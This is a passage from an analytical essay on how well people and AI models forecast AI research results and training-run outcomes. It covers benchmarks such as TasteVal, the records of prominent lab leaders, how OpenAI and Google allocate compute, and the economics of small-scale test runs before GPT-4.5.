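| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median beat a forecast of no change on all five, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. A median of hundreds of answers cancels many individual errors, so this result is weak evidence about any one respondent's skill.

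The same people did worse on probabilities. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge their ability. According to Open Philanthropy, the crowd in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered prize money, only narrowly beat chance.

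Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise is compatible with good calibration, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Underestimating progress year after year is much stronger evidence of bias.

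Scored forecasts by company staff are rarer still. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions, several of them by heads of AI companies. By August 2026, five had come due and one had come true. The site selects the most attention-getting claims, which are probably bolder than what the same people would write in a planning document. Some are also too vague to grade clearly, such as the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. None of the twelve was a forecast for a particular training run. The companies could keep better records internally. About 15,000 Google employees had placed a bet on the company's internal prediction market by late 2022, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

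A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the predictions for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical ones were mostly accurate, including the size of the largest training run of 2024, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the political and cultural ones were wrong.

### TasteVal

Choosing experiments well is related to forecasting, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use compute to run it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a person or AI model chooses experiments on eight research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model describes an experiment in words, a fixed AI coder writes and runs the code, and the person or model then reads the results and decides what to try next.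 Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Giving the coding to a separate AI keeps the programming skill of the person or model being tested out of the score.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. The score is a compute multiplier that compares researchers instead of training recipes, so a model that matches the expert's result in half the time scores 2.

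Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight problems and results vary widely between them. The baseline is also harder to beat than a typical expert because it uses the best human attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, which means much of the recent gain comes from reaching a good result sooner.

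Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 of these experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asking for the next score. They divided each error by the usual change from one experiment to the next. On this scale, the rule "same as last time" had an average error of 0.61. Repeating 24 experiments with new seeds showed that random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two figures. Few forecasting studies report both a baseline and a noise floor, which readers need to judge whether an error of 0.4 is good.

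TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. TasteVal's problems also come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, two models' multipliers roughly halved, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. None of 540 final submissions by models contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the humans' submissions.

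For large runs, the main omission is scale. Every experiment fits on one chip and the researcher sees the final result within the budget, so nobody has to predict from small models what will happen at a thousand times the compute. In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, a weakness that would matter when forecasting large runs. The strongest human experts first measured the random spread between runs and ignored improvements smaller than that.

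### Guessing which of two ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task, predicting which of two methods for the same goal scores better on more benchmarks. They took the pairs and the results from conference papers. Five experts voted on each of 45 pairs about language models, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time. Picking the best expert in each topic in hindsight raised that to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs and given access to earlier papers got 64.4% on the same 45 pairs and 77% on the full set of 1,585.

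The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and a researcher who had worked with either method for a month might do much better. The sample is also small. The system got 29 of 45 pairs right (64.4%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The 77% was measured on a large set and is far too high to be luck. But both methods in each pair came from the same paper, and published papers are a selected group in which the new method usually wins. On 35 unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

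In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and forecast whether each would pass a threshold. Letting a model read and search on its own did not measurably improve its forecasts over those it made from only the paper and the plans. Other tests don't use outcomes. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, for example, scores a model on whether it agrees with experienced safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, but the 48.9% in the earlier study is a reason not to treat expert agreement as a measure of what will work.

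### Prediction without understanding

In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Recht (2026) argues that people can predict well without understanding anything. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern. Recht draws on a family of algorithms called defensive forecasting, which choose each new prediction to cancel the errors in the previous ones. Over a long series, their predictions become statistically indistinguishable from those of someone who knows the true probabilities. According to Recht, these algorithms can satisfy both calibration checks and proper scoring rules, so whoever sets the questions and the scoring has already determined the best strategy.

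The argument is right about calibration, and it applies to scaling laws, since a fitted curve predicts the loss without explaining why it falls. It has less force against a forecaster who beats a good baseline. Under scoring rules, the algorithm is guaranteed only to do nearly as well in the long run as the best of a set of forecasting rules fixed in advance, so someone with better information can still score higher. The algorithm also needs a long series of results to correct itself, and a company about to train its largest model has no results at that scale.

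Predictions about changes to the training recipe would show understanding more clearly. A curve fitted to one recipe can't predict the effect of a new optimiser, but someone who understands the training process should be able to. *WhatWorkedBench* (2026) defines experimental understanding in roughly this way. An agent runs a limited number of experiments on a program and must then predict the effect of each component under every combination of the others. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much a written explanation improves the forecast of one fixed experiment, so an explanation that merely sounds good should score nothing. A forecaster can also register the reasoning in advance, as *AI forecasting two years in* does before checking predictions of mathematics scores. A reliable curve is enough for a company that will only ever extend its existing recipe.

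### When the forecaster controls the run

People who run the training can also make their own forecast come true. They can train for longer than planned until the loss reaches the predicted value, add data that resembles the test text, or abandon disappointing runs and count only the ones that finish. Forecasts of benchmark scores are even easier to fulfill, because companies employ people to raise particular scores. But their influence has limits. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected this work to produce high scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

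AI companies alone decide when to release their models, so a record of successful bets on release dates would not be evidence of foresight. The Information reported that in December 2025 four accounts on the betting site Polymarket made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and the bets raised suspicions that the account holders had inside information.

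A company may want its forecasters to have this influence. A team that promises a loss of 2.25, then finds and fixes the problems keeping the run from reaching it, has done something valuable. But its record depends on engineering and persistence as well as foresight, so it would be a poor guide to how well the same people could predict a run they didn't control.

To separate forecasting skill from a team's efforts to make the forecast come true, the company can fix the recipe, token count and stopping point when the forecast is made. It also gives the test text to someone outside the training team. Any later change ends the test, and the forecaster is scored on the loss just before it. Compute records provide a further check. Under the refitted Chinchilla loss formula, a team whose loss came in 1% too high could hide the miss only by using about twice the planned compute or by changing the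 recipe, and either would be detectable.

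## Reputation for foresight and authority over compute

Companies rarely have enough scored forecasts to show who is good at predicting research, but much of the authority to decide which experiments get chips still goes to people with a reputation for foresight. That reputation can rest on several abilities. Some people have accurately forecast numbers, such as the final loss of a run. Others made a single early bet on a direction, that larger models would keep improving. Some have the research taste to pick ideas that turn out well, often without predicting how well. Others are good at making large runs succeed.

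Admirers of a researcher or engineer often treat several separate abilities as one. An engineer can rescue a failing run without having predicted anything, and a researcher who believed in scale in 2017 may be no better than a colleague at choosing between two optimisers. A company that promotes someone for one of these abilities may end up relying on that person for another.

### What five research leaders predicted

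Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is probably the person best known for early conviction about scale. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017 and written it down in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis was that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two measures to keep the calculation numerically stable.

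The interview took place in early 2026, and no public copy of the document is known. Its date is uncertain because Amodei also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. The document's exact wording could matter much more to his reputation than a difference of a few months. His summary of the hypothesis contains no predicted score or date, and its list includes data quality and the choice of objective, so it fits most later successes. The claim about clever techniques is also only partly right, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023 to two ideas, the transformer and Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute.

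Amodei was also less certain than his reputation suggests. In 2023, Patel introduced him as one of the "very few people" who had seen scaling coming for years. Amodei says that when he first saw the results in 2019, he thought scaling was "a 50/50 thing", though much more likely than others believed. That was a better forecast than a figure near zero, but we can't tell from a single event whether 50% was right.

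Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his later co-founders were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published scaling curves for several fields in 2017, but they are much less well known than the people who later raised the money and trained the models.

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says this proved correct "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and calls the 90% threshold a very weak criterion. Whether the forecast was correct depends on whose code it covered.

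Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, left much better evidence. OpenAI (2024) published some of his emails during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, an early backer. OpenAI selected the emails and redacted parts of them, but the dates are clear. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that massive clusters were well worth getting but mattered less than powerful ideas, which came from top people. By June 2017, he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. The remarks don't strictly conflict, since the later one compares big experiments with many small ones. Still, his emphasis had moved towards compute in sixteen months, after OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 needed far more compute than expected.

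The emails from 2017 also contain forecasts that anyone can now score.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the one-against-one version of Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the world's best players on 11 August |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's Cube, spins a pen or rotates two balls | December 2017 | OpenAI showed the Rubik's Cube in 2019 |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered to fool a model | August 2017 | Not solved for years afterwards, if at all |
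| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | No |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Years late |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | In about the top five by 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots that still fail the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right, with GPT-3 that June |

Sutskever was right about the direction, including the need to increase spending on hardware exponentially every year, but most of his deadlines were years too early. He also thought less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. These forecasts can't explain Sutskever's authority, because he was already leading OpenAI's research when he made them.

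Of the five, Jared Kaplan has the best numerical record, because the 2020 scaling-law paper he wrote with Amodei, Alec Radford and others gave formulas that anyone could test. Its main claim, that loss would keep falling smoothly, held in much larger runs, but its advice on dividing compute between model size and data was badly wrong. Kaplan had already co-founded Anthropic and become its chief science officer when Hoffmann and colleagues showed this in 2022.

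Radford's reputation rests mainly on taste. Amodei recalls that in 2017 Radford was training GPT-1 on a small collection of fiction, and that the model did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, did much better. Continuing to scale next-token prediction was a very good choice, but Radford is not known to have published a numerical forecast apart from the shared 2020 paper. The reputation is also not known to have given Radford control over other people's compute.

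Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, is best known for making a training run succeed. His public forecasts are recent and hard to score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", a forecast with no measure or date, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. As an insider, he may also have already seen early results from the next model, so the forecast could partly describe work that OpenAI had finished.

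Pachocki's November 2026 post on perplexity is more specific. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's current test data and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says another burst of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The loss range is clear to people who can measure it on OpenAI's data, but the forecast includes no definition of a transformative ability and no probability for the 2027 advances, so almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

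Secrecy makes better records hard to find. Pachocki wrote that publishing the losses would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". Publishing internal forecasts would also inform competitors, so outsiders mostly have to judge research leaders by interviews, launch-day remarks and emails from a lawsuit.

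### Whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4

OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 names Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky as co-leads for capability prediction, under evaluation and analysis. The list has no separate credit for predicting the loss. OpenAI presented the loss forecast as a test of its optimisation infrastructure, and Pachocki led the work on optimisation as well as pretraining as a whole. Szymon Sidor was his deputy for optimisation, and David Farhi managed the team.

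Sutskever appears only under "additional contributions", with chief executive Sam Altman and four others. Radford is one of many people listed under data, and one of seven under architecture research for the part of the model that handles images. The heading "compute cluster scaling" covers work on the computers. Kaplan and Amodei had left OpenAI more than two years before it released the model.

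The list also credits Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues with "acceleration forecasting", which concerned how GPT-4's release might speed up competition between companies. There is no sign that Kokotajlo's mostly accurate technical predictions from 2021 gave him any say over research compute.

A contributor list is weak evidence of influence. A chief scientist may have set the direction years earlier and done little on the run itself, and companies have their own reasons for how they share out credit. Still, neither of the two named leaders of capability prediction became head of research. Pachocki did, after leading the work that made GPT-4 predictable. He is credited with building a system whose results followed the forecast curve, which takes a different skill from forecasting and is more useful to a company.

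### Who divides the compute

Whoever chooses the experiments controls far more compute than the final runs use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's expenses with its own estimates of what it cost to train the models that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025. The other 90% therefore includes small-scale exploration, large runs that failed or produced models for internal use only, and trial runs made to reduce the risk of larger ones. Someone had to decide how to spend the money in each case.

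At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen and Pachocki make many of these choices. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every one to two months they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research staff of about 500 can then see the priorities from how compute is divided. Chen says that exploration gets more compute than training the finished models, which agrees with Epoch's estimate. He also says that people find creative ways to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, and that the hardest decisions are the ones where he has to say no.

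Chen and Pachocki can't examine 300 projects closely that often. At half an hour each, one review would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. They presumably rely on summaries and on what they already think of the people who wrote them. If so, reputation helps some researchers' projects rank higher, in addition to giving Chen and Pachocki the authority to rank them.

Chen's example of a good decision is OpenAI's work on reasoning models. The company committed to it in 2023 or earlier, when pretraining and post-training (the training that follows pretraining) were both going well and, as he recalls, betting on something else was very unpopular. Chen has also credited the conviction of Pachocki and Sutskever. A reputation for foresight can protect a project before it has results of its own. OpenAI has since made a larger bet on an automated researcher that generates new ideas, which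 Chen and Pachocki discuss in a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025).

Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories until 2023, divided compute through a kind of market. The former Google researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie described it in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Each researcher received credits to buy chips, whose price changed with demand. Some pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Goldie remembers this as a good way to bond with others and make something happen.

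A market like this lets many people test ideas without a leader's approval, but it makes very large runs difficult. Suppose 100 researchers share 1,000 chips equally. For a run that needs 600 chips, 60 researchers would have to give up their own work, and anyone trying to buy that many chips would drive up the price. Under a central ranking, two people could order the run, although the same amount of other work would have to stop.

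Sutskever thought the size of experiments mattered more than their number, which is a reason to allocate compute centrally. In July 2017 he estimated that Google's DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work but had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go. These are a competitor's estimates, but they show how a laboratory could combine small individual allowances with one large project.

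Google merged the two laboratories in 2023 and now directs more compute from the top. It still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai says this shrinks when the company trains a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a big run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai also says researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini model. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says the incentives at leading laboratories are a carrot of compute, promotion and a share in the glory of the big run, and a stick of getting no chips at all. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing current users' needs with long-term research.

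Outsiders also judge leaders by how they divide compute. Koray Kavukcuoglu recently took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who became chairman, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*. The research firm SemiAnalysis then said the lab was no longer at the frontier, partly because it had allocated compute poorly. No public evidence shows that compute allocation caused the change of leadership. SemiAnalysis's judgment also looks premature, since Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models by December 2026.

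Much less is public about who ranks projects at Anthropic or the leading Chinese companies. Epoch finds that experiments use more compute than final runs at other companies too, but this doesn't show who chooses them. The detailed accounts of OpenAI and Google come mostly from executives, who have a reason to present the system as sensible, and from former employees. Several of those former employees now run start-ups, which gives them a motive to describe the system as broken.

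### The case for putting forecasters in charge

If most compute goes to experiments, the people who best predict the results should arguably choose which experiments to run. This argument requires four claims to all be true: some people are better than others at predicting which research will work, a company can identify them, their skill carries over to new methods, and this skill matters more than a leader's other qualities. If each claim were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

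Some people are plausibly good at predicting research results, because the results are at least partly predictable. But in the test by Wen, Si and colleagues, a trained language model picked the better of two methods more often than chance, while five human experts, who had only minutes for each pair, did not. So the fact that results are partly predictable doesn't show that respected researchers can predict them.

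A famous success is weak evidence of skill because people rarely hear about the visionaries who failed. If 100 researchers each champion a different long shot with a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, even if nobody has any special insight. The winner will have been early, confident and unpopular, just as a person with real foresight would have been. A run of varied successes is harder to attribute to luck, and Sutskever and Pachocki have each had more than one success. Judging their skill still requires knowing how many other bets they made, and companies don't publish their failures.

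Accuracy may also be the wrong quality to look for in some jobs. Chen describes researchers who have huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad, and then produce a phenomenal one just when others have begun to doubt them. Such a researcher would have a terrible forecasting record but could still be worth more than a careful colleague. This doesn't weaken the case for having a good forecaster choose among the ideas, because choosing requires telling the phenomenal one from the rest.

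Hindsight also makes good forecasters hard to identify. Once a method has succeeded, people remember their early support as stronger and their doubts as weaker than they were. Amodei's 50% in 2019 and Sutskever's cautious words about clusters in 2016 are both more hesitant than the usual story, in which people always knew. Authority can also create the evidence that supports it, because a leader who believes in reasoning models can give them the best staff and thousands of chips, while a rejected idea gets neither and produces no result to compare.

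A company could overcome much of this by recording forecasts and scoring them. OpenAI's review covers about 300 projects at a time. If Chen, Pachocki and a few colleagues each recorded a probability of success for every project, and half of the projects gave a clear result within a year, each person would have about 150 scored forecasts, far more than the 18 or so needed to tell a good forecaster from an ordinary one in the earlier example. The company would also have to fund a few low-ranked projects, chosen at random, so that it could score the rejections too.

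Scoring people on their predictions can encourage them to hide what they know. Before joining OpenAI, Chen worked in high-frequency trading, where profit gave everyone a clear and fair score. He recalls that the first instinct of anyone who discovered something was to hide it from as many people as possible, because their knowledge made them valuable. Even colleagues did not trust each other much. Researchers might behave the same way if their share of the chips depended on predicting results better than their colleagues. Secrecy hurts a laboratory more than a trading desk because a laboratory's projects build on one another.

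The claim that the skill carries over to new methods is the most doubtful part of the argument. It is also the most important, because companies don't need a visionary to use an old method. Sutskever saw in 2017 that AI needed more compute, but he expected the algorithm for general intelligence to come from agents competing in simulations. OpenAI's breakthrough came from predicting text instead. Kaplan's formulas described the fall in loss well but the division of compute badly, even though both came from the same experiments. Chen himself warns that the vision researchers develop over time can lock them into one idea of how to get good results.

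OpenAI's recent history may be another example. Chen said in December 2025 that he and Pachocki had spent the previous half year building pretraining back up. The loss of OpenAI's models had been falling slowly since 2022, which fits the forum commenter gw's guess that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If the guess is right, the leaders who were correct about reasoning models had neglected something that still worked. They also noticed and changed course within a few years, which is a valuable skill.

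There is some evidence in the other direction. Pachocki led the pretraining of GPT-4 and then backed the reasoning programme, which used a very different method, and both succeeded. Amodei argues that his old hypothesis also covers reinforcement learning, because Anthropic sees the same steady gains across a wide range of tasks. But believing that more compute will generally help is not enough to choose among the 300 projects in the spreadsheet, because nearly all of them would use more compute if they could get it.

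Even if skill at forecasting is real, recognisable and general, it might matter less than other factors. Chen says that a laboratory which ranks research above engineering has already lost, because so much of a large model depends on making the calculations faster and keeping them accurate. Leaders also have to keep their staff. Chen reports that Meta tried to recruit half of his direct reports, at first without success. Leaders also need chips to allocate. Sutskever attributed Google Brain's impressive results in 2017 to its having ten to a hundred times as many GPUs as anyone else.

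A leader's great reputation may do the most harm by making colleagues less willing to disagree. Suppose a leader is right about 70% of yes-or-no choices, and eight colleagues are each right 60% of the time, independently. A majority vote of all nine would be right about 76% of the time. If four of the colleagues start copying the leader, those five votes always form a majority, and the accuracy falls to 70%. The company would have trouble noticing the drop, because most people would still be agreeing with someone who is usually right.

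By the same arithmetic, if the leader is right 80% of the time, a vote of all nine is right only 78% of the time, so the company does slightly better by letting the leader decide. The case for letting forecasters decide therefore depends on how large their advantage is, which nobody has measured for a real research leader. A real vote is also less valuable than the one in the example, because colleagues who read the same papers make many of the same mistakes.

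Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin left Google in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Both believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and Antonoglou felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training. OpenAI's leaders already held a similar view and could act on it, which helps to explain why the belief led to a major programme there but to departures at Google. However, Antonoglou gave this account after reinforcement learning had succeeded, and researchers who left over ideas that failed are interviewed less often.

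Well-known researchers can dissent effectively by leaving. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, but she left anyway, and her start-up raised $335 million. She says it now has about as much compute as Google had offered, without her having to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Unknown researchers don't have this option, and the original company loses the idea either way.

A company can make decisions about its largest runs centrally and still limit deference to the leader. It can collect written forecasts before the leader gives an opinion, and set aside some compute for projects the leader ranked low. Google's experience suggests that this reserve needs firm protection, because Google's pool of compute for individual researchers shrank whenever the company trained a large model.

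## Forecasts in company decisions about large runs

A forecast influences how a company uses its chips more than how many it has. Once a company has a recipe and a forecast, it can launch the large run, delay it while researchers look for faults, change the recipe, or use the chips for something else, such as reinforcement learning or serving customers. By then it usually can't decide against buying the chips, because it had to order them long before it finished the ladder of smaller runs. OpenAI's team began work on GPT-4.5 in about 2023, knowing that a big new cluster was coming, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on a discussion that the team published in April 2025.

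### What a ladder is worth

In an invented example, a run costs $1 billion, and there is a 20% chance that a flaw in its recipe will make the finished model worthless. A ladder of smaller runs costs 1/300 as much, or $3.3 million, and catches 80% of such flaws, which the researchers then fix. The ladder reduces the chance of failure to 4% and the average loss per run from $200 million to $40 million, which saves the company about $157 million after the ladder's own cost.

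The result depends much more on the 80% than on the ladder's price. Each percentage point is worth $2 million.

| Flaws the ladder catches | Average saving, after the ladder's cost | Chance of a flaw after a clean ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $157 million | 4.8% |
| 50% | $97 million | 11.1% |
| 20% | $37 million | 16.7% |
| 1.7% | nothing | 19.7% |

Building the ladder is therefore an easy decision, since it pays for itself even if it catches only one flaw in fifty. Deciding whether to launch is harder. Suppose a sound model would bring in $1.2 billion. Without a ladder, the run would bring in $960 million on average, less than it costs, so the company should not launch. If a ladder that catches 80% of flaws finds none, the average rises to $1.14 billion, and launching makes sense. If the ladder catches only 20% of flaws, a clean result raises the average to exactly $1 billion, which equals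 the cost of the run, so the company would on average neither gain nor lose by launching.

A company can't easily tell which of these ladders it has, because it launches few large runs and the flaws a ladder misses are mostly ones that small models don't have. Marin tested its small models under harsh conditions for this reason. In the example, catching 90% of flaws instead of 80% would be worth another $20 million, six times the price of the original ladder. That helps explain why OpenAI also paid for separate trial runs to reduce the risk before it trained GPT-4.5.

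The example exaggerates the cost of a flaw. If the company notices the flaw after a tenth of the run, repairs it and starts again, it loses $100 million instead of $1 billion. The ladder then saves $16 million, still almost five times its price.

It also leaves out false alarms and delay. If the ladder wrongly flags 10% of sound recipes, it raises an alarm 24% of the time, and two thirds of those alarms are real. After an alarm, the company should stop and investigate if the delay would cost less than about $667 million in idle chips and lost sales, and launch anyway if it would cost more. If the managers have already decided to launch on a certain date whatever the results, even an accurate ladder has no value for that decision.

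### GPT-3 and Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. OpenAI's largest published language model at the time was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early scaling results, since Amodei recalls seeing some that year, but no known document shows that a fitted curve persuaded Microsoft to invest. Competition with Google is a documented motive. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. The email became public through the US antitrust case against Google.

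When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it already had curves showing that loss fell as a power law with compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the loss had followed the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. The power law predicted only the loss. GPT-3 became famous for learning new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, but OpenAI had published no forecast of how well it would do this, or of what anyone would pay for it.

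The scaling law strengthened the case for a large run, but it probably also led OpenAI to use its compute less efficiently. In line with Kaplan's advice to favour large models, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. According to the refit of Hoffmann's data, a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same compute, and OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of that compute. The 60% figure is rough because OpenAI and DeepMind trained on different text.

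GPT-3 then changed other companies' decisions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, recalls in a November 2025 interview with Patel that after the scaling laws and GPT-3, everyone suddenly realised they should scale. He says companies love scaling because it is a very low-risk way to invest. A company that buys more compute and data knows it will get something from pretraining, but it may get nothing from paying researchers to look for a new idea.

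### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next attempt at a much larger pretraining run produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which is about 86 million chip-hours at the low end. The team prepared for about a year before starting, and the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

The public discussion in April 2025 featured Sam Altman and three people responsible for the run: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side, Amin Tootoonchian, the system architect, and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency. It is the most detailed account by insiders of a decision to launch a run of this size. They had tested each proposed feature in small models to see whether its benefit would persist as the models grew, and they were surprised by how differently the features scaled. By their account, forecasts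 influenced which features went into the recipe, but the plan to do a large run came earlier, with the cluster.

OpenAI's team started training GPT-4.5 with many issues unresolved, as it almost always does, because it tries not to delay a run unreasonably. The unsigned summary *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) attributes this partly to the wish to use the newest chips as soon as they arrive.

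A ladder can miss rare bugs, as one of the faults shows. The engineers were seeing several kinds of error that seemed unrelated, and they voted on the likely cause. The correct answer got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, on a path through the code that most users never reach. Fixing it cleared up all the symptoms. A bug that rare would hardly ever affect a small run. The engineers found it while the large run was under way, so it didn't ruin that run.

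According to the same summary, Selsam said that the scaling law held up well for GPT-4.5. That is plausible, but it is the team's own verdict, and OpenAI has not published the predicted loss. Deciphr AI quotes the team as saying that some changes made during the run helped more than expected, so a good final loss would reflect those changes as well as the original curve. By OpenAI's later figures, the loss fell by less than 4% from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Hoffmann's law gives a drop of just under 3% for a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute, though on different text, so anyone who knew the law should have expected a small drop.

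Besides a lower loss, the GPT-4.5 team wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, but this was a slogan rather than a forecast because nobody defined how to measure it. Altman said in April that people liked GPT-4.5 much more than OpenAI had expected, but many others were disappointed. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* calls the model a letdown after GPT-4 and attributes this mainly to the many models OpenAI had released in between, which made it hard to see what the extra pretraining had added. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI first offered the model to subscribers on its most expensive plan, who were probably unusually keen on new models.

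The price made matters worse. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That was 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was still deciding whether to keep offering the model to developers. The technical paper originally included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI deleted within hours. Even an exactly correct forecast of the model's loss could have failed to warn OpenAI of these problems.

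On the day GPT-4.5 launched, Mark Chen used the result to defend the strategy, telling Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the model "really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". If the loss did follow the curve, he was right that scaling still lowered it. But OpenAI had already spent the money, and his remark did not settle whether another tenfold increase would be worth paying for.

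### Spending the compute elsewhere

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the choice by comparing the returns from pretraining and post-training. Until late 2024, companies typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one that had needed $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget.

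Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, even though those numbers might have seemed to favor doing so. Experiments on a larger model take longer and use more compute, and OpenAI did not have enough suitable training problems. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

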